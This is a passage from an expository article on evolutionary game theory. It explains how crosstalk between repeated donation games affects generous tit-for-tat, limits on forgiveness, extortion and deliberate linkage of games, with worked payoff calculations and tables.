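Take N = 16, q = 1/3 and γ = 0.2. Then g is 0.0133 and a is 0.983. Because of crosstalk, GTFT players actually cooperate with each other slightly less often than this, at a rate of (1 − g)a + gq = 0.974. With the defector they cooperate at a rate of q + 14g(a − q) = 0.4545, well above the 1/3 that forgiveness alone would produce. Averaged over all 15 partners, a GTFT player cooperates at a rate of 0.939. The payoffs per game are:

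GTFT: 3 × (14/15) × 0.974 − 0.939 = 1.79

ALLD: 3 × 0.4545 = 1.36

The next table repeats this arithmetic, which uses only the published equations, for other crosstalk rates:

| γ | GTFT players cooperate with each other | GTFT players cooperate with ALLD | GTFT payoff | ALLD payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100% | 33% | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| **0.2** | 97% | 45% | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| **0.413** | 95% | 58% | 1.73 | 1.73 |
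| **0.5** | 94% | 63% | 1.71 | 1.88 |
| **1** | 88% | 88% | 1.59 | 2.65 |

The defector overtakes the GTFT players just above γ = 0.41, the threshold that Reiter and colleagues report. It does so mainly because its own payoff rises. Between γ = 0 and γ = 0.5, the GTFT players lose only 0.14 per game, while the defector gains 0.88. At γ = 0.5, the GTFT players still cooperate with each other 94% of the time, but they also give the defector much of the help they owe to other players. GTFT can therefore protect a group against the spread of defection and still leave the defector better off than anyone else.

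This also explains why a larger group does not solve the problem. In a very large complete network, one defector has almost no effect on how GTFT players treat each other, and they earn close to 2. But the defector's payoff approaches 1 + 2γ, which exceeds 2 when γ is above 0.5. With q = 1/3, the threshold for γ is 0.10 in a group of 4, 0.41 in a group of 16 and 0.49 in a group of 100. It rises with group size but never exceeds 0.5.

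### The effect of the network

Without crosstalk, average payoffs are the same whether the 16 players form a circle or a complete network. The GTFT players average 1.84 and the defector earns 1.00. With crosstalk, the circle protects cooperation better. Reiter and colleagues found that GTFT players did better than the defector up to γ = 0.85 on the circle, compared with 0.41 on the complete network. The thresholds for the square lattice and the network with six neighbours lay in between.

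On the circle, each player has only two neighbours, so a player's last partner is often also the current one. At γ = 0.5, a player therefore acts on the wrong memory in a quarter of rounds, compared with 47% for a player with 15 neighbours. This makes the defector's neighbours more likely to respond to its own past behaviour. Solving the steady-state equation for the circle at γ = 0.5 gives the defector a payoff of 1.44 and the GTFT players an average of 1.78.

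That average hides large differences between players:

| Position on the circle at γ = 0.5 | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **The defector** | 1.44 |
| **Next to the defector** | 0.70 |
| **Two steps away** | 1.71 |
| **Three steps away** | 1.93 |
| **Four steps away** | 1.99 |

From the second step away from the defector onward, each further step reduces a player's loss by more than three quarters. Most players therefore lose little, but the defector's two neighbours earn less than half as much as the defector does.

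The threshold of 0.85 comes from comparing the defector with the average GTFT player, including those on the far side of the circle. This is appropriate if people compare themselves with the whole population, as players do in Reiter and colleagues' simulations of how strategies spread. A player who could see only the adjacent players would get a different impression, because even without crosstalk the defector earns 1.00 and each of its neighbours earns only 0.83.

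The threshold also depends on the size of the circle because it is based on an average. A single defector on a very large circle affects only a tiny share of the players, so the others average almost 2. The defector can't match this at any crosstalk rate, since its payoff is 1.85 even at γ = 1. In a complete network, the defector's payoff would approach 3.

In all of these cases, every pair of neighbours is equally likely to play next. Reiter and colleagues also simulated a 5 × 5 lattice with γ = 0.5 in which players along the central row met each other ten times as often as other neighbours. Defection spread much faster along this row than above and below the defector. According to the methods section, the other 24 players used GTFT, but the figure is labelled TFT. The row would matter under either strategy. A player next to the defector on the row plays 10 of every 22 games with it, compared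 with one in four for the players above and below. The player on the row then passes the effect on mainly to the next player along, whom it also meets often. Defection can therefore spread mainly through close relationships, even between people who have always treated each other well.

### Recovery from a single defection

A cooperator who defects once by mistake has a much smaller effect than a permanent defector. Reiter and colleagues started a group of generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) players in full cooperation, had one defect in the first game, and allowed no further errors. They then counted the games until every memory was of cooperation again.

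Without crosstalk, the mistake affects only one pair. The victim forgives it immediately with probability q. Otherwise the victim stores a D, and nothing more happens until the same two players meet again. If each of the N players has k neighbours, there are Nk/2 pairs, so this takes Nk/2 games on average. The victim then retaliates, and the other player forgives with probability q or stores a D in turn. It takes 1/q such meetings on average before one of them forgives the other, so the expected recovery time is

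1 + (1 − q) × (1/q) × (Nk/2) = 1 + Nk(1 − q)/(2q).

With N = 16 and q = 1/3, recovery takes 33 games on the circle, 65 on the square lattice, 97 with six neighbours and 241 on the complete network. A pair has to meet the same number of times to recover on every network, but it meets less often when there are more pairs. More forgiveness makes recovery much faster, reducing it on the complete network from 1,081 games at q = 0.1 to 61 at q = 2/3.

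In the simulations, groups recovered faster as crosstalk (γ) increased, even though crosstalk can carry a defection into other games. Reiter and colleagues attribute this to more frequent memory updates. Crosstalk first replaces a player's memory of the current partner with the player's latest memory, and the game then updates it again. These updates tend to favour cooperation among GTFT players, who always return cooperation and sometimes forgive defection.

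This can't be the whole explanation, because at q = 1/3 a slip still leads to an average of 3 defections, including the slip, whatever the crosstalk rate. Crosstalk changes when these defections happen. Without it, only one of the two players remembers a D at a time, and each retaliation waits until they meet again. With crosstalk, Bob may respond to Alice's slip by defecting on the next person he meets, and when he next meets Alice, he may act on a memory of someone else and cooperate. Several D memories can then exist at the same time and disappear in parallel.

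Recovery can take much longer when D memories follow one another than when they overlap. On the complete network, a given pair meets once every 120 games on average, so three successive D memories last an average of 360 games. If all three begin at about the same time, the last one disappears after an average of 220 games.

Faster recovery does not help against an ALLD player, who defects in every game. GTFT players can forgive each defection, but more follow, and crosstalk spreads the effects of some to games with other players. Crosstalk also leads GTFT players to cooperate with the defector more than its own conduct would justify. A player who defects only once gets no lasting advantage of this kind, because it cooperates like everyone else afterward.

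The difference between a single D memory and a permanent defector is even larger for TFT. In the group of three TFT players, a single D memory led to full defection with probability 1/6. By the same reasoning, the probability is 1/240 in a complete network of 16 TFT players, which has 240 memories. If one of the 16 is a permanent defector instead, full defection is certain.

The spread of defection can also act as a deterrent. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, studied large populations in which players meet at random and cannot recognize their opponents. These players can still sustain cooperation through "contagious" punishments, in which anyone who has suffered a defection starts to defect on others. A player who defects therefore risks losing cooperation throughout the population. Ellison showed that this equilibrium does not require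 extreme patience and remains nearly efficient with small amounts of noise. But the threat deters only players who consider its consequences. An ALLD player defects regardless, and the resulting punishment lowers the other players' payoffs.

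## How forgiving a strategy should be, and which strategies evolve

In a complete network of 16, GTFT players who forgive a third of all defections keep cooperating with each other, but a lone defector earns more than they do once γ passes 0.41. Both results depend on how much the players forgive. Reiter and colleagues point out that forgiveness stops defection from spreading to other games but also benefits a defector, because GTFT players forgive them as readily as they forgive each other.

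The steady-state equation shows how quickly the first effect works. In a complete network with one defector, GTFT players cooperate with each other at the rate

q / (q + g(1 − q)),

where g = γ/(N − 1) is the probability that crosstalk makes a player act on the memory for the defector. When g is small, a small q is enough to bring this rate close to 1. The table gives the results for 16 players with γ = 0.2, b = 3 and c = 1:

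| q | GTFT players cooperate with each other | GTFT payoff | ALLD payoff | GTFT lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (TFT)** | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.02** | 60% | 1.12 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| **0.07** | 85% | 1.57 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| **0.33** | 97% | 1.79 | 1.36 | 0.42 |
| **0.51** | 99% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0 |
| **0.60** | 99% | 1.81 | 2.02 | −0.22 |

Reiter and colleagues measure how forgiving a strategy should be in two ways. Maximum generosity, q_M, is the largest q at which the GTFT players earn at least as much on average as a lone defector. Most robust generosity, q_R, is the q that gives them the largest lead over the defector. In the table, q_M is 0.51 and q_R is 0.07.

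### The upper limit

In a very large complete network, one defector barely affects how GTFT players treat each other, so they earn b − c. When one of them meets the defector, the player uses the right memory with probability 1 − γ and then cooperates with probability q. With probability γ the player uses a memory for somebody else, almost certainly another GTFT player, and cooperates. The defector therefore receives cooperation at the rate (1 − γ)q + γ, and the GTFT players do at least as well if

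b[(1 − γ)q + γ] ≤ b − c.

Solving for q gives

q_M = 1 − c / (b(1 − γ)).

Without crosstalk, this limit is 1 − c/b. Crosstalk lowers it to what it would be if cooperation cost c/(1 − γ) instead of c, so γ = 0.5 has the same effect on the limit as doubling the cost. Once γ reaches 1 − c/b, misdirected cooperation alone gives a defector as much as the cooperators earn, and no level of forgiveness is low enough.

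For a complete network of any size, Reiter and colleagues derive

q_M = 1 − [(b + c(N − 1)) / (c + b(N − 1))] × 1/(1 − γ).

With b = 3 and c = 1, this gives:

| γ | 4 players | 16 players | 100 players | Very large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| **0.2** | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| **0.4** | none | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| **0.5** | none | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
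| **0.6** | none | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| **Above 2/3** | none | none | none | none |

Smaller groups have lower limits because q_M is based on comparing the defector's payoff with the other players' payoffs, and in a small group a player's actions have a larger effect on what the others earn. When a player in a group of 16 cooperates, that player loses 1 and the average payoff of the other 15 rises by 3/15, or 0.2, so the player loses 1.2 relative to the others. Receiving cooperation gives the player a relative gain of 3 + 1/15, or 3.07. The ratio of this loss to this gain is 0.39, which replaces c/b = 0.33 in the formula. With two players the ratio is 1, so a GTFT player who forgives at all earns less than a defecting partner.

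With crosstalk, q_M also depends on the network. Without crosstalk, q_M for 16 players is 0.61 on both the circle and the complete network. With complete crosstalk (γ = 1), no level of forgiveness works on the complete network. The circle still allows some, because half the time a player's previous partner is also the current one. Solving the steady-state equation for the circle gives a q_M of about 0.26.

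### Falling behind and doing badly

A defector can earn more than every other player but less than it would have earned by cooperating. Suppose 15 players in a complete network use GTFT with q = 0.1 and γ = 1. A lone defector earns 1.875 per game and the others average 1.125. The defector would have earned 2 by cooperating, because in a group this small some of the harm it causes comes back to it.

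The forgiveness that a group can sustain therefore depends on which comparison its members make. Pal and colleagues used the Nash equilibrium condition, under which a player compares defecting with cooperating. For pure upstream reciprocity in games that almost never end, their formula reduces to a limit of

(b − c) / (b + c(n − 2))

in a population of n players. This is 2/17, or 0.12, for 16 players, and the payoff formulas of Reiter and colleagues give the same value at γ = 1 when the defector makes that comparison. For 50 players it is 0.04. Pal and colleagues also found that players who mix several kinds of reciprocity can afford less forgiveness the more they rely on paying forward.

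People who imitate whoever earns more may copy the defector in this example, even though defecting lowered the defector's own payoff. In simulations by Pal and colleagues with 50 players, b = 5 and only upstream reciprocity available, populations mostly defected even in long games where cooperative equilibria existed.

### The most robust level of forgiveness

The formula for q_R on a complete network is longer:

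q_R = −γ/(N − 1 − γ) + √[ (N − 2)γ((b − c)(N − 1) − bNγ) / ((c + b(N − 1))(1 − γ)(N − 1 − γ)²) ]

Without crosstalk, q_R is 0, so TFT has the largest lead over a defector. As γ increases, q_R rises and then falls. With 16 players, b = 3 and c = 1, it peaks at 0.077 when γ is about 0.32 and returns to 0 at γ = 0.61, where q_M also reaches 0.

Reiter and colleagues explain that forgiveness rises and then falls as crosstalk becomes more frequent because it both limits the spread of defection and raises the defector's payoff. When crosstalk is rare, a little more forgiveness prevents most of the spread and gives the defector little. When crosstalk is frequent, players can no longer prevent the spread, so they protect their lead over the defector better by keeping the defector's payoff down.

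"Most robust" refers only to the size of the lead over the defector, and players get that lead by cooperating less with each other. At γ = 0.4, GTFT players with q = 0.07 cooperate with each other 75% of the time and earn 1.38, while the defector earns 1.00. At q_M = 0.35, they and the defector would both earn 1.74. A group that wanted high payoffs for its members and did not expect anyone to imitate the defector would forgive much more than q_R.

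### Does crosstalk require more forgiveness?

Reiter and colleagues write in their paper's title that crosstalk "requires stronger levels of forgiveness". This is true compared with TFT, which needs no forgiveness when γ and the error rate are both zero but collapses if a defector is present and γ is above zero. However, players who already forgive should not necessarily forgive more as crosstalk increases, because the upper limit on forgiveness falls throughout and q_R rises only up to a point.

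To see what happens to the range in between, suppose that a group of 16 wants its GTFT players to cooperate with each other at least 90% of the time and also to earn at least as much as the defector. The rate formula gives the smallest q that meets the first requirement, and q_M is the largest that meets the second:

| γ | Smallest q for 90% cooperation | q_R | q_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
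| **0.2** | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| **0.4** | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| **0.5** | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The range narrows from both ends and disappears at about γ = 0.49. The 90% standard is arbitrary, but changing it would move only the lower end of the range. At γ = 0.2, players with q = 0.05 would have to forgive more to meet the 90% standard, while players with q = 0.5 could stay as they are. At γ = 0.4, players with q = 0.5 would have to forgive less.

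In a larger complete network with a single defector, the lower limit on q is smaller. With 100 players and γ = 0.4, a q of 0.04 is enough for 90% cooperation, because crosstalk rarely involves the defector. Crosstalk then narrows the range of q mostly by reducing the upper limit, so players mainly need to limit their generosity. The body of the paper, which recommends some generosity "but not too much", fits these results better than its title does.

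### Strategies that resist every reactive invader

A strategy that keeps out ALLD might still lose to some other mutant. For the complete network, Reiter and colleagues compared residents who all use one reactive strategy with a single mutant who uses any other. More cooperative mutants have the advantage if the residents' degree of reciprocity, r, is above the threshold r_M = 1 − q_M, and less cooperative ones if it is below. LaPorte and Nowak expressed the same rule, with c/b as the threshold, by drawing a line to the TFT corner of the square.

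As without crosstalk, three classes of residents therefore leave no single mutant with an advantage:

- **Conditional cooperators** use (1, q) with q below q_M. They already cooperate fully, so no mutant can be more cooperative.
- **Defectors** use (p, 0) with p below r_M. They end up defecting on each other, so no mutant can be less cooperative. ALLD belongs to this class.
- **Equalizers** have p − q exactly equal to r_M, so every mutant earns the same as the residents.

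With 16 players, b = 3 and c = 1, increasing crosstalk from zero to γ = 0.5 raises r_M from 0.39 to 0.78. This lowers the maximum q for conditional cooperators from 0.61 to 0.22 and raises the maximum p for defectors from 0.39 to 0.78. Above γ = 0.61, r_M exceeds 1 and only strategies with q = 0 resist every mutant.

Resistance here means only that a single mutant cannot earn more than the residents, so more forgiving mutants can still take over a GTFT population by neutral drift.

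### Imitation with rare new strategies

Reiter and colleagues simulated 16 players on the circle, the square lattice and the complete network, with b = 10 and c = 1, to find out which strategies a population would learn. Strategies spread by the usual payoff-based imitation, with a selection strength of 1.

Mutant strategies come from anywhere on the square, but they are so rare that each one either takes over the population or dies out before the next appears, so everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time. Players earn payoffs from their neighbours on the network but may imitate anyone in the population. Reiter and colleagues chose this rule to isolate the effect of crosstalk. If players copied only neighbours, cooperators could form clusters and mostly help each other, which would favour cooperation on networks with few links.

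The populations spent most of their time close to either ALLD or the right-hand edge of the square, where p is near 1 and q lies between 0 and q_M. At γ = 0.5, cooperative strategies evolved on the circle and the lattice but not on the complete network. Reiter and colleagues show that the results are the same if strategies spread by inheritance, with successful players leaving more offspring.

Cooperation fails on the complete network even though GTFT does well against a lone defector at these payoffs. When γ is 0.5 and q is 1/3, the GTFT players earn 7.83 and the defector earns 6.25. Their q is also half the limit q_M, which is 0.67. To succeed in an evolving population, however, a cooperative strategy must also be able to replace defectors and then survive a long series of mutants of every kind.

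### How long cooperation and defection last

Reiter and colleagues counted how many random mutants it took, on average, to replace a resident population of ALLD or GTFT (q = 1/3). The residents made slips at a rate of about 0.1%.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mutants needed to replace ALLD** | 41 | 116 |
| **Average strategy that replaces ALLD** | (0.76, 0.16) | (0.65, 0.10) |
| **Mutants needed to replace GTFT** | 697 | 105 |
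| **Average strategy that replaces GTFT** | (0.98, 0.66) | (0.74, 0.67) |

Without crosstalk, GTFT lasts 17 times as long as ALLD, and its successor is usually another cooperative strategy. With crosstalk at γ = 0.5, GTFT lasts slightly less time than ALLD. Its average successor is almost as likely to cooperate after a defection as after cooperation, so defectors can easily exploit that successor.

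Crosstalk makes ALLD harder to replace because it takes more cooperators before they earn more than defectors. In a group of 16 at γ = 0, three GTFT players with q = 1/3 are enough to earn more than the 13 defectors. At γ = 0.5, it takes seven. With fewer GTFT players, imitation favors the defectors, so GTFT can spread only by chance. TFT-like mutants have the best chance of replacing ALLD at both crosstalk rates.

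Crosstalk makes GTFT easier to replace because it reduces the payoff a player loses by choosing a worse strategy. Without crosstalk, a single mutant using the average successful strategy, (0.74, 0.67), earns 1.36 less per game than the GTFT residents. At γ = 0.5 it earns only 0.42 less, because the residents often respond to the mutant as if it were one of them and to each other as if they were the mutant. The mutant is still at a disadvantage, consistent with the analysis of single invaders, but in a group of 16 a disadvantage this small leaves it a fair chance of taking over by accident.

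Neutral drift adds to the problem. With b = 10, crosstalk at γ = 0.5 lowers q_M from 0.83 to 0.67, so q doesn't have to drift as far before defectors can invade.

The crosstalk rate could drift in the same way if players could change it. In simulations by Pal and colleagues where new strategies appeared rarely, mutants who passed help forward (upstream reciprocity) often took over populations that cooperated through direct reciprocity, since the two behave alike as long as everyone cooperates. Defectors then invaded. In one set of long games with few errors, players used upstream reciprocity 30% of the time and rarely cooperated when they did.

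### What the simulations leave out

A population of sixteen players with very rare mutants is unfavourable to cooperation even without crosstalk. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated larger populations with memory-one and memory-two strategies. With 100 players and few mutations, many populations got stuck in defection. With 1,000 or more players, frequent mutation and fairly strong selection, populations reached high levels of cooperation even when the cost of cooperating was 99.7% of the benefit.

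Nowak attributes the difference to the drift towards leniency that usually ends cooperation. Frequent mutation slows this drift in a large population by maintaining a mixture of strategies, but makes cooperation end sooner in a population of 100. Mutants in these simulations tended towards extreme strategies, with probabilities of cooperating near 0 or 1, and cooperation was much less successful without that bias.

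Nowak's model has no crosstalk, so it does not show whether a large and varied population could withstand it. The failure at γ = 0.5 on the complete network may therefore be partly due to the small population and the rarity of mutants. But even a larger population would have an upper limit on the crosstalk it could withstand. When the cost is 95% of the benefit, GTFT players in a very large complete network can outperform a lone defector only if γ is below 5%.

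The imitation rule also fits poorly with one explanation for crosstalk, that players confuse their partners. Under the rule, a player who confuses Alice with Charlie can still compare accurate average payoffs with any member of the population. In their work on limited payoff memory, Glynatsi and colleagues note that such comparisons require people to remember or calculate their payoffs against everyone else. Nowak recounts their finding that players who judge strategies by recent payoffs evolve to forgive less. If players remember only their last payoff, q cannot exceed 1/2, however large the benefit of cooperation. People with poor memories may therefore have a lower limit on forgiveness than q_M suggests.

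### Starting points that lead to cooperation

Reiter and colleagues also studied adaptive dynamics, in which mutants differ only very slightly from the residents and the population always moves in the direction that raises a mutant's payoff fastest. There is no luck in this process, so the starting strategy determines the outcome. On the complete network, p and q change at the rates

dp/dt = q h(r)/(1 − r) and dq/dt = (1 − p) h(r)/(1 − r),

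where h(r) is positive when r is above r_M, negative when it is below, and zero when they are equal. Both probabilities therefore rise if the residents reciprocate strongly enough, and both fall if they do not.

Dividing one equation by the other shows that q² + (1 − p)² stays constant, so a population moves along a circular arc centred on the TFT corner. It stops at full cooperation on the right-hand edge, at full defection on the bottom edge, or at an equalizer if the arc meets the line r = r_M first. Crosstalk keeps the arcs the same but moves the line of equalizers towards the TFT corner, so less of the square lies on the cooperative side.

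With 16 players, b = 10 and c = 1, a population reaches full cooperation from 31% of the starting points on the square without crosstalk, 20% at γ = 0.5, 5% at γ = 0.75 and none above γ = 0.83. A population that starts near ALLD never reaches cooperation in this model at any crosstalk rate. It can in the simulations with random mutants, because a mutant from elsewhere on the square may take over by chance.

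### Extortion

Crosstalk also helps extortionate strategies. In an isolated pair, a player using such a strategy never earns less than the partner, and the partner's best response is to cooperate unconditionally. The extortionate reactive strategies are those of the form (p, 0) with p between c/b and 1.

Extortion does poorly in large populations without crosstalk. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, explain that extortioners meet each other more often as they spread, and two extortioners hold each other's payoffs to zero. In their simulations, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about 10 or fewer. In larger populations, extortioners could still help WSLS evolve, because they could replace ALLD by drift and then give way to WSLS. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*,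 likewise found that extortioners in large populations were a passing stage between selfish strategies and compliant ones, whose users never earn more than their partners.

Adami and Hintze reached a similar conclusion in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012). They found one exception, in which players who could recognize others with the same strategy remained stable while exploiting outsiders. However, they expected opponents to evolve ways to evade this recognition.

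Generous strategies win in large populations. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous zero-determinant strategies, which cooperate fully with each other and leave the player worse off than the partner after any departure from cooperation. Some of these are robust, meaning that when selection is weak, no mutant can replace them with a probability above 1/N, where N is the population size. Except when they were very small, evolving populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust strategies as chance would predict.

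Crosstalk reverses the result for extortion by making it unprofitable to cooperate with extortioners. Suppose that b = 3, c = 1 and everyone in a large complete network uses the extortionate strategy (1/2, 0). Without crosstalk, a lone ALLC player receives cooperation half the time and earns 3/2 − 1 = 1/2, while the extortioners earn almost nothing from each other. At γ = 0.5, the extortioners respond to their memory of the ALLC player's cooperation only half the time, and to their memory of another extortioner's defection the other half. The ALLC player now receives cooperation a quarter of the time and earns 3/4 − 1 = −1/4.

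An extortionate strategy resists any single reactive mutant if p is below r_M. In a very large network without crosstalk, r_M equals c/b, so no extortionate strategy meets this condition. Small populations and crosstalk both raise r_M, and once it exceeds 1, all extortionate strategies are stable. In simulations with 16 players and b = 10, Reiter and colleagues found that it took an average of 2 mutants to replace (0.4, 0) without crosstalk and 182 at γ = 0.9. As γ approached 1, the population spent more than ten times as long near extortionate strategies as it would have without selection.

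Reiter and colleagues note that a rare mutant among these stable extortioners no longer gains by cooperating unconditionally and does best to be extortionate too. Since q is 0 and p is below 1, such a population ends in mutual defection and everyone earns nothing, just as under ALLD. A player's willingness to return cooperation then has no effect because nobody cooperates, so p can drift along the bottom edge of the square. The population therefore defects for much of the time it spends near extortion at high crosstalk rates.

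## When players link their games by choice

In the crosstalk model of Reiter and colleagues, players sometimes respond to the wrong partner, at a fixed rate γ that they cannot change. People can also let one game affect another on purpose. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns driving their children to school and also lend each other tools. If Bob skips his turn, Alice may refuse to lend him her ladder. This is called linkage, because her strategy in one game depends on what happened in the other. Whether linkage benefits her depends largely on whether she plays both games with the same person.

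### One partner in several games

Economists first studied linkage among firms that compete in several markets. Two firms that keep their prices high everywhere can each threaten a price war in every market if the other undercuts it in one. In 1990, Bernheim and Whinston asked whether such multimarket contact helps firms collude. Their irrelevance result is that it does not if the firms and the markets are all alike. Contact in more markets makes the punishment larger, but a firm that expects to be punished in all of them will also cheat in all of them.

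Donation games show the same thing. Suppose Alice and Bob play two at once, each with b = 3 and c = 1, and both permanently stop cooperating in both games after any defection. A player who defects then does best to defect in both games at once, which earns 6 in that round and nothing afterward. Cooperating in both earns 4 per round, or 4/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation therefore does at least as well as defection if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as in a single game.

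Linkage does help if the games differ. Let one game have b = 5 (the high game) and the other b = 3 (the low game), with c = 1 in both. If the games are played separately, cooperation requires a δ of at least 1/5 in the high game and 1/3 in the low game. If they are linked, cooperation earns 6/(1 − δ) and defection in both games earns 8, so a δ of 1/4 is enough for both. At δ = 0.3, Alice and Bob can cooperate in the low game only if they link it to the high one, where the threat of losing future cooperation is more than enough to deter defection.

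*Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (Donahue, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) mentions another exception, which Matsushima studied in 2001. Contact in several markets can help firms that monitor each other imperfectly, because several noisy signals about one rival are more reliable together than any one alone.

The leverage players gain by linking games can also sustain harmful cooperation. In *Interactions across multiple games*, Bendor, Bolte and colleagues (2022) study teams that face some tasks where cooperation benefits society and others where it amounts to corruption. They identify the conditions under which a team can keep cooperating on the useful tasks only if its members also cooperate on the corrupt ones.

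### Why linked strategies evolve

Multimarket theory shows which outcomes are possible, but not which ones players would learn to reach. Donahue and colleagues studied this learning in what they call multichannel games, in which two players repeat several games with each other at the same time. A reactive strategy for two games needs eight probabilities. Four are the probabilities of cooperating in the high game after each combination of the partner's last moves (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the high game first), and the other four are the same for the low game. A player who treats the games separately uses only some of these strategies. For example, TFT in the high game and ALLD in the low game is (1, 1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0, 0).

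Some strategies have players always cooperate after their partner has cooperated in both games. When the games never end, such a strategy is an equilibrium if no defection gains the partner more than they lose from the response. After Bob has defected in one or both games, Alice cooperates with probability h in the high game and l in the low game. Her response lowers Bob's payoff by 5(1 − h) + 3(1 − l), which has to be at least 1 if he defected in one game and at least 2 if he defected in both.

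If Alice keeps the games separate, she can cooperate after a defection with probability at most 0.8 in the high game and 0.67 in the low one, the usual GTFT limits. If she links them, only the total across both games matters. She can then forgive Bob completely in the low game, even if he defected there, as long as she cooperates with probability at most 0.8 in the high game. She can also cooperate with the same probability in both games, up to 7/8 after one defection and 3/4 after two. The strictest strategy is (1, 0, 0, 0; 1, 0, 0, 0), "cooperate only if you cooperated in both". Against it, Bob gains 1 by defecting in one game and loses 8 in the next round.

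This flexibility also explains how linkage can matter when the games are identical. It does not make any new outcome possible, but it increases the number of strategies that sustain full cooperation, so players are more likely to find one. Suppose players always return full cooperation and choose their other probabilities at random. The equilibrium conditions then give the share of these strategies that are equilibria:

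| Benefits in the two games (c = 1) | Games kept separate | Games linked |
|---|---|---|
| **3 and 3** | 44% | 69% |
| **5 and 3** | 53% | 81% |
| **5 and 1.5** | 27% | 65% |

Linkage adds most when one of the games offers little reason to cooperate.

Donahue and colleagues simulated a population of 50 in which players imitated successful strategies and new strategies rarely appeared. The benefit of cooperation was 5 in the high game and 3 in the low game. Players who had to keep the games separate cooperated 74.1% of the time in the high game and 37.5% in the low game. Most populations cooperated in the high game and defected in the low game. When players could link the games, both rates rose, to 87.2% in the high game and 64.4% in the low game.

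The strategies that evolved resembled GTFT, except that a defection in either game reduced a player's cooperation in both. It took more than 18,000 random mutants to displace a fully cooperative equilibrium strategy when players could link their games, compared with about 1,000 when they kept the games separate.

Linking games also helps players who remember their own moves. Players with separate games tended to use WSLS in games where the benefit b was at least twice the cost c. Players who could link their games evolved a rule that Donahue and colleagues call Cooperate if Coordinated. Its users cooperate in every game if the two players' last moves matched within each game, and otherwise defect in every game. This rule is an equilibrium if the total benefit across games is at least twice the total cost. With benefits of 5 and 1.5 and a cost of 1 in each game, WSLS fails in the low-benefit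 game, but Cooperate if Coordinated works in both because the total benefit of 6.5 exceeds 4, twice the total cost.

Linking games helps only when players need repetition to cooperate. Donahue and colleagues found that linkage could slightly reduce cooperation in coordination games, where cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator.

### A different partner in each game

Crosstalk matters most when people have several partners. Suppose Alice plays the high game with Bob and the low game with Charlie, and she cooperates with either of them only if both cooperated with her. If Bob defects, he loses 5 in the next round and Charlie loses 3. Bob loses no more than he would if Alice ignored Charlie, so linking the games gives him no extra reason to cooperate.

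It even weakens Bob's incentive to cooperate, because Alice will defect on him whenever Charlie has defected, whatever Bob does. If Charlie cooperates in a fraction f of rounds, Bob gives up 1 by cooperating and gains 5f on average, so cooperating stops being worthwhile when f is below 1/5. Alice can therefore lose a reliable partner because her other partner is unreliable. Charlie has only 3 to gain, so he should give up on Alice if Bob cooperates less than a third of the time.

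Rossetti and colleagues tested whether players would learn to link their games in this situation. They compared three arrangements of four players, with the same benefits of 5 and 3. In the first, each player plays only one game. In the second, each pair plays both games. In the third, each player has a different partner in each game, so the players form a ring. Alice plays the high game with Bob, who plays the low game with Dana, who plays the high game with Charlie, who plays the low game with Alice.

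Everyone starts as an unconditional defector. At each step, a randomly chosen player draws a new random strategy for one of their games, also chosen at random. The player compares their current payoff with what the new strategy would have earned if nobody else had changed anything. The larger the improvement, the more likely the player is to switch, and even an improvement of 0.01 leads to a switch with probability 0.88. Rossetti and colleagues preferred this rule to imitation because a strategy that suits one player's partners may not suit another's.

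Players who had the same partner in both games learned to cooperate fully only after that partner had cooperated in both. They cooperated more than players with a single game did, and almost equally often in the high and the low game. Players with different partners cooperated less than players with a single game, and what they did in one game depended little on the other. This ranking held at different error rates, game lengths and strengths of selection. However, people in an experiment by the same team cooperated less when they played two games with one partner.

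In further simulations, reported in their supplement, Rossetti and colleagues started every player on a chosen strategy and measured how long average cooperation took to cross 50%. A linked version of GTFT lasted longest with one partner, and ALLD lasted longest with two.

Players with two partners cooperate less even though they hardly link their games. When the simulation forced players to keep their games separate, all three arrangements produced the same cooperation rates, so the option to link games must cause the drop. One likely reason is that random strategies nearly always link the games in some way. To return Bob's cooperation reliably, Alice needs a high probability of cooperating both when Charlie has cooperated and when he has defected. If she draws these two probabilities at random, both exceed 0.9 only 1% of the time, whereas a single probability does so 10% of the time. With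 a single partner, the second probability doesn't need to be high, since a lower value helps to deter defection.

Players in the ring could also have used linkage to punish a defector indirectly. If Bob defects on Alice, she could defect on Charlie, Charlie on Dana, and Dana on Bob. Economists call this community enforcement. Players did not learn it in these simulations, even in a ring of four.

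The simulations suggest that players would choose to link games with the same partner but have little reason to choose crosstalk between partners. Such crosstalk is easier to explain as a habit or a failure of memory.

### Imperfect recall

Rossetti and colleagues also modelled imperfect recall, in which a player occasionally swaps the two outcomes of the last round. If Bob defected in the high game and Charlie cooperated in the low game, Alice remembers that Bob cooperated and Charlie defected, and she bases both of her next moves on that memory. The swap has no effect when both partners made the same move, or when her strategy treats CD and DC alike.

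For players with different partners, this closely resembles crosstalk. Suppose Alice uses GTFT with both partners and swaps their moves with probability ε. (Here ε stands for recall errors, not slips.) Whatever Charlie has done, an act of cooperation by Bob raises Alice's chance of cooperating with him by (1 − ε)(1 − q), because only an accurate memory connects her reply to his move. Leaving aside anything that comes back to Bob around the ring, the most that Alice can forgive him is

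q = 1 − c / (b(1 − ε)).

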